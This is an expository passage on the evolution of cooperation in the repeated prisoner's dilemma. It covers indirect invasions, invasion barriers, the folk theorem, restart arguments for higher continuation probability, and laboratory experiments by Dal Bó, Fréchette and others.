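In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant spreads by drift and gives a second mutant an advantage it did not have before. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that indirect invasions are possible from every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the continuation probability is large enough. The theorem covers strategies of any complexity, so more sophisticated forms of reciprocity can also be invaded this way.

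A strategy is evolutionarily stable if every sufficiently rare mutant does worse. Earlier results had shown that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this standard, because neutral mutants always exist. Infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable, which requires only that no rare mutant does better. The 2016 theorem shows that none of these can also withstand the mutants that can invade after a neutral mutant has spread.

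Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain why cooperative equilibria can be displaced. Cooperation needs the threat of punishment to stay stable, but in equilibrium nobody has to carry out the threat. A mutant that has lost the ability to punish is therefore neutral, and once it is common, a strategy that exploits the missing punishment can invade.

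A population of defectors can also be displaced. Suspicious tit for tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Among players who always defect, it never cooperates, so it is a neutral mutant. If it becomes common, a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other's last move loses c in the first round and earns b − c in each later one. That player profits if δ is above c/b, the same threshold as for tit for tat.

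The share that the neutral mutant must reach depends on the direction, and δ affects the two shares very differently. The table below uses b = 3 and c = 1. The first column of shares is the limit on unconditional cooperators given above. The second comes from the same kind of comparison, counting the two rounds in which the new cooperator loses c to a partner who always defects.

| δ | Unconditional cooperators needed before defectors can invade tit for tat | Suspicious tit-for-tat players needed before cooperators can invade always defect |
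|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 56% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 66% | 1% |

A neutral mutant that starts as one individual among N has probability 1/(Nm) of reaching a share m before dying out. In a population of 100 at δ = 0.5, the probability of reaching the share needed to leave cooperation is 3 percent, and the probability of reaching the share needed to leave defection is 1.7 percent. At δ = 0.9, these probabilities are 1.6 and 10 percent. If both neutral mutants arise equally often, a longer future makes cooperation somewhat harder to leave and defection much easier to leave. Populations should then spend more of their time cooperating as δ rises, without ever cooperating permanently.

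### What happens in simulations

Simulation results are broadly consistent with those above. In their 2018 paper, García and van Veelen represent strategies as finite automata. An automaton has a set of internal states, each of which specifies a move and which state follows each possible move by the other player. The number of states is unlimited, so evolution can reach practically any deterministic strategy. Each generation, players meet in random pairs, reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, and mutate with a probability of one in 10,000. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 plus one point in every cell, so the barriers and shares above apply unchanged.

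At δ = 0.75, populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. The larger populations were at a Nash equilibrium nearly all the time but never stayed at one permanently. In the simulations for the 2016 theorem, indirect invasions made up more than 80 percent of the transitions in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000. Chance has more effect in smaller populations and can by itself push them out of an equilibrium that selection favours.

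van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of Equilibrium II*, used the same payoffs and varied δ from 0 to 1. They conclude that a high continuation probability is good for cooperation. It did not make cooperation complete, even in games without any discounting. Graser and colleagues ran a finer grid, with a population of 100, δ from 0.01 to 0.95 and b from 1 to 6 times c. With fixed partners, average cooperation was nowhere above 78.5 percent, although tit for tat's barrier is about 1 percent in the most favourable corner of the grid. Cooperation rises with δ in these simulations as a broad tendency in long-run averages. The theorem on indirect invasions doesn't guarantee that it rises at every step.

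Graser and colleagues also let players leave a partner and find another. Tit for tat is then no longer an equilibrium, because a mutant can defect on a partner in the first round, leave, and do the same to the next. But the option to leave also makes a population of defectors easier to invade. A player who defects and then leaves is a neutral mutant among defectors, and once such players are common, a player who defects first, stays, and cooperates with any partner who also stayed can invade. This can happen at any δ. Averaged over the grid, cooperation was 42 percent higher with the option to leave than without it.

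The averages depend on which mutations can happen. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, studied the eight deterministic strategies that specify a first move, a response to cooperation and a response to defection. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit for tat was the most common strategy unless selection was very strong. When a mutation could change only one of the three instructions, always defect overtook tit for tat at a much lower strength of selection. The two strategies differ in both the first move and the response to cooperation, so a single mutation could no longer turn always defect into tit for tat.

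*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reports that mutations make cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. The payoffs above suggest one way this could happen. If mutation keeps a few defectors in the population, tit for tat earns more than always cooperate, because a tit-for-tat player loses c to a defector only once while an unconditional cooperator loses it in every round. At δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the difference is 9 points per encounter with a defector. Selection then favors tit for tat, and more strongly when interactions are long. Occasional mistakes also separate the two strategies, because tit for tat retaliates against a player who defects by accident and always cooperate does not.

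### Needing the smallest share

García and van Veelen conclude from their theorem that no equilibrium is fundamentally more stable than any other. Bendor and Swistak prove in *The Evolution of Norms* (2001) that norms with efficient outcomes are more stable than norms with inefficient ones. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off, so mutual cooperation is efficient and mutual defection is not.

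The two results use different measures of stability. One measure is the share of the population a strategy needs for selection to keep it in place, whatever the rest of the population plays. Under a standard evolutionary dynamic, cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest share. Less efficient strategies need larger shares, and strategies of pure defection need the largest.

The invasion barrier is the share of the population that a new strategy must exceed to displace the existing one. At δ = 0.9, with b = 3 and c = 1, tit-for-tat players do better than defectors once they exceed about 6 percent of the population, so defectors can displace them only by exceeding about 94 percent. As δ approaches 1, the two thresholds approach 0 and 100 percent.

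Tit for tat needs more than 6 percent of the population to resist cleverer invaders. Suppose the invaders defect in the first round, then cooperate with partners who also defected and defect forever against those who cooperated. They get the benefits of cooperation from one another and exploit each tit-for-tat player once. At δ = 0.9, tit for tat needs 53 percent of the population to resist them, compared with the 94 percent that always defect needs to resist tit for tat.

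Both results can be true because the share a strategy needs measures how large a group of invaders it can survive when selection favors it. Selection does not act against neutral mutants, so they can reduce tit for tat's share while everyone still earns the same. By the time defectors arrive, that share may be too small to hold them off. Bendor and Swistak do not dispute this. They argue that because of neutral mutants, no strategy in a repeated game can achieve more than weak stability, in which selection stops a mutant from spreading but does not eliminate it.

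So cooperative reciprocity is the easiest equilibrium to reach and to maintain against selection, but it is not permanent. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), an early version of the theorem on indirect invasions, similarly concludes that populations will on average be "(reasonably) cooperative" despite the instability.

Bendor and Swistak also propose a remedy, punishing people for what they do to third parties. They prove that strategies without such sanctions cannot stabilize behaviour in any game with a real strategic conflict. Two-party reciprocity gives nobody a reason to act against a neighbour who has stopped punishing defectors, but third-party sanctions can supply one. However, these sanctions require people to know what happened in interactions they weren't part of, which direct reciprocity does not.

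### When complicated strategies cost more

Neutral drift between tit for tat and always cooperate requires them to earn exactly the same, so even a small penalty for complexity favours the simpler strategy. van Veelen and García subtract k from each player's payoff for every internal state in their strategy. Always cooperate and always defect need one state each, and tit for tat needs two. An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players earns k more than they do, so tit for tat is no longer an equilibrium at any δ.

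More generally, no equilibrium strategy can have a punishment state that goes unused, because a mutant would gain by dropping it. Some cooperative strategies meet this condition by starting every relationship in the punishment state. They defect for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperate, and start over if the other player defects. Starting over acts as a punishment of that many rounds, so the thresholds for one and two rounds of punishment also apply to these strategies if k is small enough.

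Even these strategies have a neutral mutant that keeps the same number of states but ignores the other player's defections, and always defect can invade once it is common. Always defect itself becomes evolutionarily stable at every δ. It also has a uniform invasion barrier, which is a minimum share that any rival must exceed, whatever its strategy. For tit for tat as the rival, with payoffs normalized per round, the barrier is

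x* = (c(1−δ) + k)/(δ(b−c)).

With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 0.01, the required share of reciprocators is 6.1 percent at δ = 0.9, compared with 5.6 percent when k = 0. As δ approaches 1, the share falls to 0.5 percent rather than to zero.

In the simulations, evolution with complexity costs often does not end in defection. When k is tiny, a more complex strategy that always defects against its own kind earns almost exactly as much as simple always defect, and in a finite population it can still become more common by drift and make it possible for cooperators to spread. Selection acts on a small disadvantage more reliably in a large population than in a small one. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019), the published version, reports that average cooperation can lie anywhere between zero and its level without complexity costs, depending on how small the costs are and how large the population is.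 In the 2012 simulations, a cost of 0.1 per state brought cooperation close to zero even at δ = 1, the highest possible continuation probability.

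## Why a higher continuation probability usually helps

Grim trigger, tit for tat, and win-stay lose-shift each have a single threshold for the continuation probability δ. If two players can use one of these strategies in equilibrium at some δ, they can also use it at every higher δ. The reason applies to many games besides the prisoner's dilemma.

### The deterrence inequality

Suppose a player defects in a round where their strategy calls for cooperation. Write g for what they gain in that round. Write ℓ₁ for what the defection costs them one round later, compared with the payoff they would have had by cooperating all along, ℓ₂ for the cost two rounds later, and so on. The round k steps ahead takes place with probability δᵏ, so the defection does not pay if

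g ≤ δℓ₁ + δ²ℓ₂ + δ³ℓ₃ + …

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the one-round gain from defecting, g, is 1. A player who defects then loses 2 in every later round against grim trigger, but only once against win-stay, lose-shift. Solving the inequality for δ gives a minimum of 1/3 for grim trigger and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift. If a player can continue in several ways after defecting, the inequality has to hold for each of them.

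If no loss is negative, no term on the right shrinks as δ rises, and the left side stays the same. An inequality that holds at one δ therefore holds at every higher δ. The weight on distant losses grows by the largest factor. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the weight of a loss in the next round by 1.8 and that of a loss ten rounds away by about 357. Strategies that spread their punishment over several rounds therefore depend heavily on a high δ.

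### Too much compensation

A defector's loss in a later round is negative if they do better in that round than they would have done had they not defected. Suppose two players agree that after a defection, the defector has to cooperate for one round while the partner defects. The partner then makes up for this by cooperating for three rounds while the original defector defects. After that, both cooperate again.

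With b = 3 and c = 1, the defector gets −1 instead of 2 in the punishment round and 3 instead of 2 in each of the three compensation rounds. The losses are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the condition is

1 ≤ 3δ − δ² − δ³ − δ⁴.

| δ | Expected later loss | Does defecting pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.06 | No |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | No |
| 0.7 | 1.03 | No |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | Yes |

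The strategy deters defection only when δ is between about 0.44 and 0.72. Below that range, the game is too likely to end before the punishment. Above it, the defector is too likely to collect the compensation, which would cancel the punishment entirely at δ = 1. Two rounds of compensation would not cause this problem, because even at δ = 1 the defector's net loss would be 1, equal to the gain from defecting.

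This calculation tests whether a player would defect while both are still cooperating, but not whether the partner would provide the compensation, which means accepting a payoff of −1 three times in a row. If any refusal leads to permanent defection, the partner is willing to do this only when δ is at least 0.69. The strategy is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium only for δ between about 0.69 and 0.72.

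A negative loss does not always do this. With Axelrod's payoffs, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit for tat has losses of 3, −2, 3, −2 and so on, yet tit for tat deters this behaviour at every δ of 2/3 or more. The compensation strategy fails because the rest of the game after the punishment round favours the defector.

Berg's *Extremal Pure Strategies and Monotonicity in Repeated Games* proves that if players can sustain any sequence of moves in equilibrium at one δ by threatening the harshest credible punishment, they can also sustain it at any higher δ, provided that the harshest punishment has not become milder. In the prisoner's dilemma it never does, because permanent defection holds a player to P at any δ. The sequence may include rounds with payoffs below P, as when players take turns exploiting each other. But at every point, the rest of the sequence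 must be worth at least as much to each player as permanent defection, or that player would already have left it. Putting more weight on the future therefore cannot weaken a player's incentive to stay.

In other games, a higher δ can make the harshest punishment milder. A credible punishment often starts with a heavy loss and ends with better rounds that reward the punished player for accepting it, and a higher δ gives those better rounds more weight. Berg constructs a game with four actions per player in which the harshest punishment leaves a player with an average payoff of 3.0003 at δ = 0.34 but 3.02 at δ = 0.35. As a result, the players can sustain an outcome that gives each of them 3.03 in every round at δ = 0.34 but not at δ = 0.35, since either could get 3.04 once by deviating. Berg suspects that such cases are rare in games of economic interest.

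### The folk theorem

If a strategy stops working at a higher δ, players may be able to switch to another that gives them the same payoffs. So the important question is which average payoffs they can reach in some equilibrium, whatever strategies they use.

The best-known answer is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria. It covers any pair of payoffs that two players could average by combining outcomes of the one-round game, as long as each player gets more than the other could hold them to by playing as harshly as possible. For any such pair, a subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players exactly those payoffs whenever δ is close enough to 1.

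In the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent can hold a player's payoff to P but no lower, the proof extends the argument for grim trigger. The players agree on a schedule of moves that averages out to the target payoffs, and if either departs from it, both defect permanently. A player who departs gains at most a fixed amount once, but loses the difference between the target and P in every later round. The expected number of later rounds, δ/(1−δ), grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so the expected loss exceeds the gain when δ is high enough.

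The theorem covers a wide range of outcomes. With b = 3 and c = 1, these include full cooperation, which gives each player 2 per round. They also include average payoffs of 2.6 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob, which result if Bob cooperates in every round and Ann defects in 60 percent of them. If a random signal decides each round whether Ann may defect, Bob gives up 1 in the current round by cooperating to keep an expected 0.2 in each later round. He will do so only if δ is at least 0.83.

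A better schedule lowers the required continuation probability, δ, to 1/3. Suppose Ann defects in the first round while Bob cooperates, and both cooperate from then on. At δ = 1/3, Bob's expected total is −1 + 2 × 0.5 = 0, so he is just willing to accept. The normalized payoffs are 2.67 for Ann and 0 for Bob. If a lottery before the first round selects this path with probability 0.9 and steady cooperation with probability 0.1, the average payoffs are again 2.6 for Ann and 0.2 for Bob.

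This works for every payoff pair that the folk theorem covers. Berg gives a formula for the lowest δ at which all of them are attainable. In this game, that δ is 1/3 if the players share a random signal and 2/3 if they do not. Just below 1/3, the only equilibrium is permanent defection, so with a shared signal the set of attainable payoffs jumps at 1/3 from a single point to every pair the theorem covers. Fudenberg and Maskin give a similar example in which many new equilibria appear at δ = 1/2.

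The theorem guarantees only that each payoff pair is attainable when δ is close enough to 1. It doesn't rule out that a pair attainable at δ = 0.5 is unattainable at 0.6 and attainable again at some higher δ. According to Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (2024), theorists sometimes focus on the limit as δ approaches 1 because the equilibrium payoffs at a particular δ are usually hard to characterize.

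Nor does the theorem predict which equilibrium players will reach. A higher δ adds alternatives to permanent defection without removing it.

### Starting afresh

If players share a random signal, a direct argument shows that a higher δ never removes an attainable payoff. Suppose two players have an equilibrium for continuation probability δ and now play a game with a higher one, δ′. Before each round after the first, they use the signal to decide whether to continue the equilibrium or restart it. With probability δ/δ′ they continue from where they were, and otherwise they ignore all past play and begin again from the first round.

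A run of the equilibrium reaches its next round only if the game continues, with probability δ′, and the players do not restart, with probability δ/δ′. Each run therefore continues with probability δ′ × δ/δ′ = δ, the continuation probability for which the equilibrium was designed. A new run begins the same way whatever the players did before, so the prospect of a restart is worth the same whether a player defects or cooperates and does not affect that choice. A player who had no reason to deviate at δ therefore has none at δ′.

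The algebra confirms this and also shows that payoffs stay the same. Let V be a player's expected total at δ after some history of play, and W the corresponding total at δ′ with restarts. Let V₀ and W₀ be the totals at the start of the game. After every history,

W = V + (δ′−δ)W₀/(1−δ).

The last term does not depend on the history, so W and V rank a player's options in the same order. At the start of the game, the equation gives (1−δ′)W₀ = (1−δ)V₀, so the normalized payoffs at δ′ and δ are equal.

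The compensation strategy deters defection at δ = 0.7 but not at δ = 0.9. If players at δ = 0.9 continue the strategy with probability 0.7/0.9, or about 78 percent, and restart it otherwise, it deters defection again. A restart cancels any compensation still owed, so a defector can no longer count on collecting all of it.

Restarts are more useful when players can't see each other's moves clearly. Wolitzky analyses two partners who each choose between working and shirking, with the same average payoffs as the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The partners see only whether their joint result was good or bad. Suppose the result is good with probability 0.9 if both work and 0.5 if only one does. Under grim trigger, the partners work until the first bad result and shirk from then on. This is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.59. As δ rises, the incentive to work grows, but the payoff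 falls because a bad result will sooner or later occur by chance, and the partners then shirk for the rest of a longer relationship.

| δ | Payoff per round, grim trigger | Payoff per round, grim trigger with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.54 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.75 |

The restarts in the last column keep the effective continuation probability at 0.59. Wolitzky gets the same number from a slightly different strategy, which he calls tolerant grim trigger. After a bad result, the partners use a shared signal to decide whether to ignore it or to shirk permanently. He shows that 1.75 is the most they can get in any equilibrium where both always make the same choice as each other. A higher δ lets them punish less often, but each punishment destroys more value, and the two effects cancel out. In this class of equilibria, raising δ beyond 0.59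 therefore neither helps nor hurts them.

Restarts preserve bad payoffs as well as good ones. At δ = 1/3, Ann and Bob's one-sided arrangement gave them payoffs of 2.67 and 0. They can keep these payoffs at δ = 0.9 by restarting with probability 63 percent before each later round, with Ann defecting in the first round of every run. If they followed the original path without restarts, Ann's single defection would count for less in the longer game, and the payoffs would be 2.1 and 1.7.

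### Who proved it

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) gives the first general proof, which is the result Dal Bó cites. A standard version of the argument uses promises instead of restarts. A player's normalized payoff is an average of today's payoff, with weight 1−δ, and the normalized payoff they expect from tomorrow on, with weight δ. In the arrangement above, Bob gets −1 today and a promise of 2 from tomorrow on, which averages to 0 at δ = 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the future has more weight, so a promise of about 0.11 gives him the same average.

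The new promise also has to be an equilibrium payoff. It always lies between the old promise and the average itself, which are both equilibrium payoffs, and players with a shared random signal can reach anything in between by lottery. Pearce and colleagues do not list such a signal as a separate assumption, but their technical conditions amount to having one in a game like the prisoner's dilemma, as Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi (2000) point out in *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*.

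The restart proof appears as part of a lemma in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000). The players there have even less information than Wolitzky's partners, because each sees a private and occasionally wrong signal of what the other did. The proof still works because it requires only that both players know when to restart.

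The equilibrium also requires restarts to give good payoffs at high δ. Each player starts by randomizing between a version of grim trigger and permanent defection, with probabilities that make the two equally attractive. When mistakes are vanishingly rare, the probability of starting with grim trigger equals the invasion barrier of tit for tat, so it falls steeply as δ rises. Restarts lower the effective δ to just above the threshold, where nearly everyone starts by cooperating. Without a shared signal, players who are patient enough can get a similar effect by splitting the game into several interleaved ones.

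All of this assumes that players know δ precisely. They need it to choose the restart probability, and Bhaskar and Obara's players also need it to choose how often to begin with grim trigger. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study what players can achieve if they know only that δ is high. They look for strategies that remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high δ.

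In the prisoner's dilemma with visible moves, requiring equilibria to survive small changes in δ rules out almost no payoffs. Players can sustain any feasible payoff pair above P for both by rotating among the four outcomes in suitable proportions and threatening permanent defection. But if each player has only a private indication of the other's move, and the two players' errors are independent, permanent defection is the only equilibrium that survives. Cooperation there requires players to be exactly indifferent between some of their options, and a small change in δ destroys the indifference. So the claim that a higher δ helps is well supported where players can see each other's moves. Where they cannot, it may depend on their knowing the odds of another round more exactly than people usually do.

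### The premises

The arguments for a higher δ rely on five premises, though not every argument needs all five. Each premise fails in some situations, and the cases below drop them one at a time.

1. **Losses are never negative.** A defection must not lead to later rewards that outweigh the punishment. Some negative losses are harmless, but the three rounds of compensation above were not. The restart argument can do without this premise, because it changes the strategy along with δ.

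2. **Punishment is worth carrying out.** The deterrence inequality takes the losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on as given, but they occur only if the other player really imposes them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who expect each other to defect have no reason to do anything else. In other games, punishing can hurt the punisher more than the defector.

3. **The players share a random signal.** They need one to restart at the same moment, or to reach a payoff between two others by lottery. Without it, the best attainable payoff can fall as δ rises.

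4. **The set of competing strategies is fixed.** The inequality compares a reciprocator with one particular deviation. In an evolving population, a change in δ also affects how all the other strategies fare against one another, and therefore which of them a reciprocator is likely to meet.

5. **The stakes do not change with δ.** The gain g and the losses are fixed numbers in every argument above. If a player can use a single round to weaken the other for good, the gain from doing so lasts as long as the relationship would have, and a higher δ raises g as well as the cost of retaliation.

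## What people do in experiments when continuation becomes more likely

In a laboratory prisoner's dilemma, the stakes stay the same from round to round and punishing a defector also protects the punisher, so most of the premises above hold. People should therefore cooperate more as the continuation probability δ rises. Players with some experience do, but a high δ does not guarantee much cooperation, because players must also believe their partner is likely enough to reciprocate.

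### Random stopping

Experimenters set the continuation probability, δ, by ending the game at random, using a die or a computer's draw. Participants then move on to new partners, and researchers often call the rounds with one partner a match. Participants know δ, and most understand what it implies about the length of a match. When Dal Bó asked people how many rounds to expect, their average guess was 1.96 at δ = 1/2 and 3.81 at δ = 3/4, close to the correct answers of 2 and 4.

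His main experiment involved 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, matches ended at random, with δ at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, they lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the expected lengths at those values of δ. He needed the fixed matches because a higher δ also means more rounds on average, and people might cooperate more just because the match is longer. Nobody met the same partner twice, and the order of pairings ensured that a participant's choices could not influence anyone they would meet later.

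Participants played up to ten matches in each setting, and Dal Bó bases his main figures on matches from the fourth onwards. Cooperation averaged 9 percent in one-shot games, 27 percent at δ = 1/2 and 38 percent at δ = 3/4. The next table gives the percentage who cooperated in each of the first four rounds.

| Type of match | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1/2 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 13 |
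| Exactly two rounds | 13 | 7 | | |
| δ = 3/4 | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| Exactly four rounds | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

The length of a match and uncertainty about when it would end each affected cooperation. In the first round, 35 percent of people cooperated when the match had four fixed rounds, compared with 10 percent in a one-round game. By the last of the four fixed rounds, cooperation had dropped to the level of one-shot games. In the fourth round at δ = 3/4, when players could still expect four rounds including that one, cooperation was three times as high.

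Dal Bó also tested whether small changes in payoffs affect cooperation when they determine whether it is an equilibrium outcome. With the payoffs described earlier (100, 65, 35, 10), grim trigger's threshold is 0.54. A second version, with R = 75 and P = 45, lowers it to 0.45. At δ = 1/2, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome only in the second version, and both players cooperated in 19 percent of cases there, against 3 percent in the first. At δ = 3/4, which is above both thresholds, both cooperated in 26 percent of cases in the second version and 21 percent in the first.

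In the first version, players at δ = 1/2 could still have done better than permanent defection by taking turns, but they hardly did. Only one of the two players cooperated in 29 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent in the second version, where turn-taking is not an equilibrium, and that difference is small enough to be chance. A screen displayed a random number every ten seconds so that pairs could coordinate, but the participants ignored it. The argument that a higher δ never removes an attainable payoff relies on players using such a signal.

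### Being above the threshold is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave people far more practice. Their 266 participants, undergraduates at New York University, each played between 23 and 77 matches under a single combination of payoffs and δ. T was always 50, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48. Grim trigger is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when R is 40 and 0.08 when R is 48, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium outcome in five of the six combinations.

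The table also lists the invasion barrier of tit for tat and grim trigger. In the laboratory, this barrier applies to participants' beliefs. If it is 72 percent, a participant should cooperate in the first round only if they think they have more than a 72 percent chance of meeting a reciprocator.

| R | δ | Invasion barrier | Cooperation in the first match | Cooperation in all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
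| 32 | 1/2 | None (δ below the threshold) | 28% | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 81% | 22% | 20% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 72% | 40% | 18% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 27% | 26% | 59% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 38% | 41% | 35% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 16% | 56% | 76% |

Over all matches, raising δ from 1/2 to 3/4 increased cooperation at every R. The increase ranged from 10 percentage points at R = 32 to 41 points at R = 40, where the barrier fell from 72 to 27 percent.

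The barrier also predicts cooperation better than the distance between δ and the threshold does. With R = 48 and δ = 1/2, δ is 0.42 above the threshold, compared with 0.35 when R = 40 and δ = 3/4. People cooperated more in the second case (59 percent against 35 percent), where the barrier was lower.

These gaps widened with practice. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, the share of cooperative first moves fell from 29 percent in matches that began within a session's first ten rounds to 5.5 percent in those that began around round 115. In the two combinations where cooperation was an equilibrium but the barrier was above one half, the share fell from 31 to 22 percent. In the three where the barrier was below one half, it rose from 47 to 71 percent, although in three of the nine sessions with those combinations, cooperation was lower in the last match than in the first.

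This divergence is expected if people learn about each other as they go. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016; journal version 2018), participants were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a match if their previous partner had done so. They were another 6 points more likely if their previous match had lasted fifteen rounds instead of five, even though δ was the same. A few early encounters can therefore move two groups that start close to the barrier to opposite sides of it.

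The survey pools 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. It also helps to explain why the earliest experiments found so little. Roth and Murnighan, who introduced random stopping in 1978, had each person play only one match per setting, against a programmed opponent. Their payoffs are equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The survey's estimates for the same payoffs, fitted to the later experiments, give these percentages of people who cooperate in the first round:

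| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's participants | 19 | 30 | 36 |
| Estimate for a first match | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Estimate for a seventh match | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Estimate for a fifteenth match | 20 | 50 | 81 |

People new to the game cooperate about half the time, whatever the continuation probability. With experience, they learn to defect when the game is likely to end soon and to cooperate when it is likely to last.

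Payoffs still matter when δ is high. By the seventh match, first-round cooperation ranged from 0 to 76 percent across fourteen sets of payoffs at δ = 3/4, and from 30 to 87 percent across three sets at δ = 0.9. When cooperation was an equilibrium but the barrier was above one half, people cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. They cooperated at high rates only when the barrier was very low.

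### A stricter threshold

Grim trigger's threshold doesn't depend on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, because two grim-trigger players never receive it. A person who is unsure about their partner has to take S into account. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proposed a higher threshold that includes it:

δ* = (T−R+P−S)/(T−S).

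The formula is easier to understand when rearranged into grim trigger's condition with one more term on the right:

(R−P) × δ/(1−δ) ≥ (T−R) + (P−S).

The extra term, P−S, is what a cooperator loses in the first round against a defector. The condition applies to a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect. Against grim trigger, playing grim trigger earns more than always defecting by the expected later gain on the left minus T−R. Against a partner who always defects, it earns P−S less. With even odds, grim trigger is the better choice when the gain in the first case exceeds the loss in the second. The invasion barrier therefore falls to one half at δ*, and game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when δ is above δ*. In the donation game, δ* equals 2c/(b+c), which is 0.5 for b = 3 and c = 1, while grim trigger's own threshold is 1/3.

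Blonski and colleagues derived their rule for predicting cooperation from axioms rather than from beliefs about the partner, and showed that only one rule satisfies them all. Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, lists five axioms. First, rescaling the payoffs must not change the prediction. Second, there must be a single threshold δ above which people cooperate and below which they do not. Third, this threshold must approach 1 as S falls without limit. Fourth, it must approach grim trigger's threshold as S rises to P. Fifth, the incentives R−P, T−R and P−S must enter additively, with equal weight on the last two. The second axiom assumes that raising δ never stops cooperation, so the theory's success in experiments is better evidence of where the threshold lies than of whether there is only one.

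Blonski and colleagues found that their threshold, δ*, predicted cooperation well. Cooperation was very rare in one treatment where δ was 3/4, which is above the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 but below the δ* of 0.9. δ* was higher because the loss from cooperating with a defector was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection.

Breitmoser proposes a different explanation for why the threshold works. He re-analysed four experiments and found that people usually cooperated after mutual cooperation and seldom after mutual defection. After a round in which only one player cooperated, both players were about equally likely to cooperate next. Breitmoser calls this pattern Semi-Grim. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment with R = 40 and δ = 3/4, the cooperation rates were 93 percent after mutual cooperation, 12 percent after mutual defection, 44 percent for someone who had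 just been exploited and 51 percent for someone who had just exploited the partner. A tit-for-tat player would defect after being exploited and cooperate after exploiting the partner.

He proves that a certain kind of Semi-Grim equilibrium exists if and only if δ is at least δ*. Suppose a player cooperates with probability p after mutual cooperation, q after either one-sided outcome, and r after mutual defection, and that these probabilities leave the partner indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every situation. Let V be how much higher the partner's expected total payoff is when the player cooperates in the current round than when the player defects.

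- Defecting on a cooperating player earns the partner T−R now and lowers the chance of cooperation next round from p to q. Indifference requires T−R = δ(p−q)V.
- Defecting on a defecting player saves P−S and lowers the chance from q to r. Indifference requires P−S = δ(q−r)V.
- A partner who defects on a cooperating player gets T, and one who cooperates with a defecting player gets S. Both outcomes are one-sided, so the player's next move has the same probability q in either case and the totals differ only by the current payoffs. Hence V = T−S.

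Adding the first two equations gives (T−R) + (P−S) = δ(p−r)(T−S). Since p−r cannot exceed 1, δ must be at least δ*. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a pair at δ = 0.5 would cooperate after mutual cooperation, cooperate with probability 1/2 after a round in which only one player cooperated, and defect after mutual defection.

Breitmoser estimates that at least half of the participants behaved this way in experiments where such an equilibrium exists. Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute a later version of this claim in their survey. After the fourth match, five simple strategies exactly fitted 84 percent of play in matches of more than one round: always cooperate, always defect, grim trigger, tit for tat and suspicious tit for tat, which opens with defection. Always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat together made up most of the strategies in 15 of the 17 treatments for which the survey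 reports them. Almost nobody used win-stay, lose-shift.

Neither side's evidence is decisive. Simple rules easily fit data from short matches, and a mixture of people following different fixed rules can produce intermediate averages like Breitmoser's. The threshold does not depend on which side is right, because it can also be derived by assuming that a partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect.

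### Larger groups

If doubt about what others will do reduces cooperation, then people should cooperate less in larger groups even when the equilibrium threshold stays the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, tested this with groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Enlarging a group usually changes the payoffs and therefore the threshold, so they made each player's payoff depend on the fraction of the others who cooperated. This kept the payoffs for full cooperation, full defection and being the only cooperator or only defector the same at every size.

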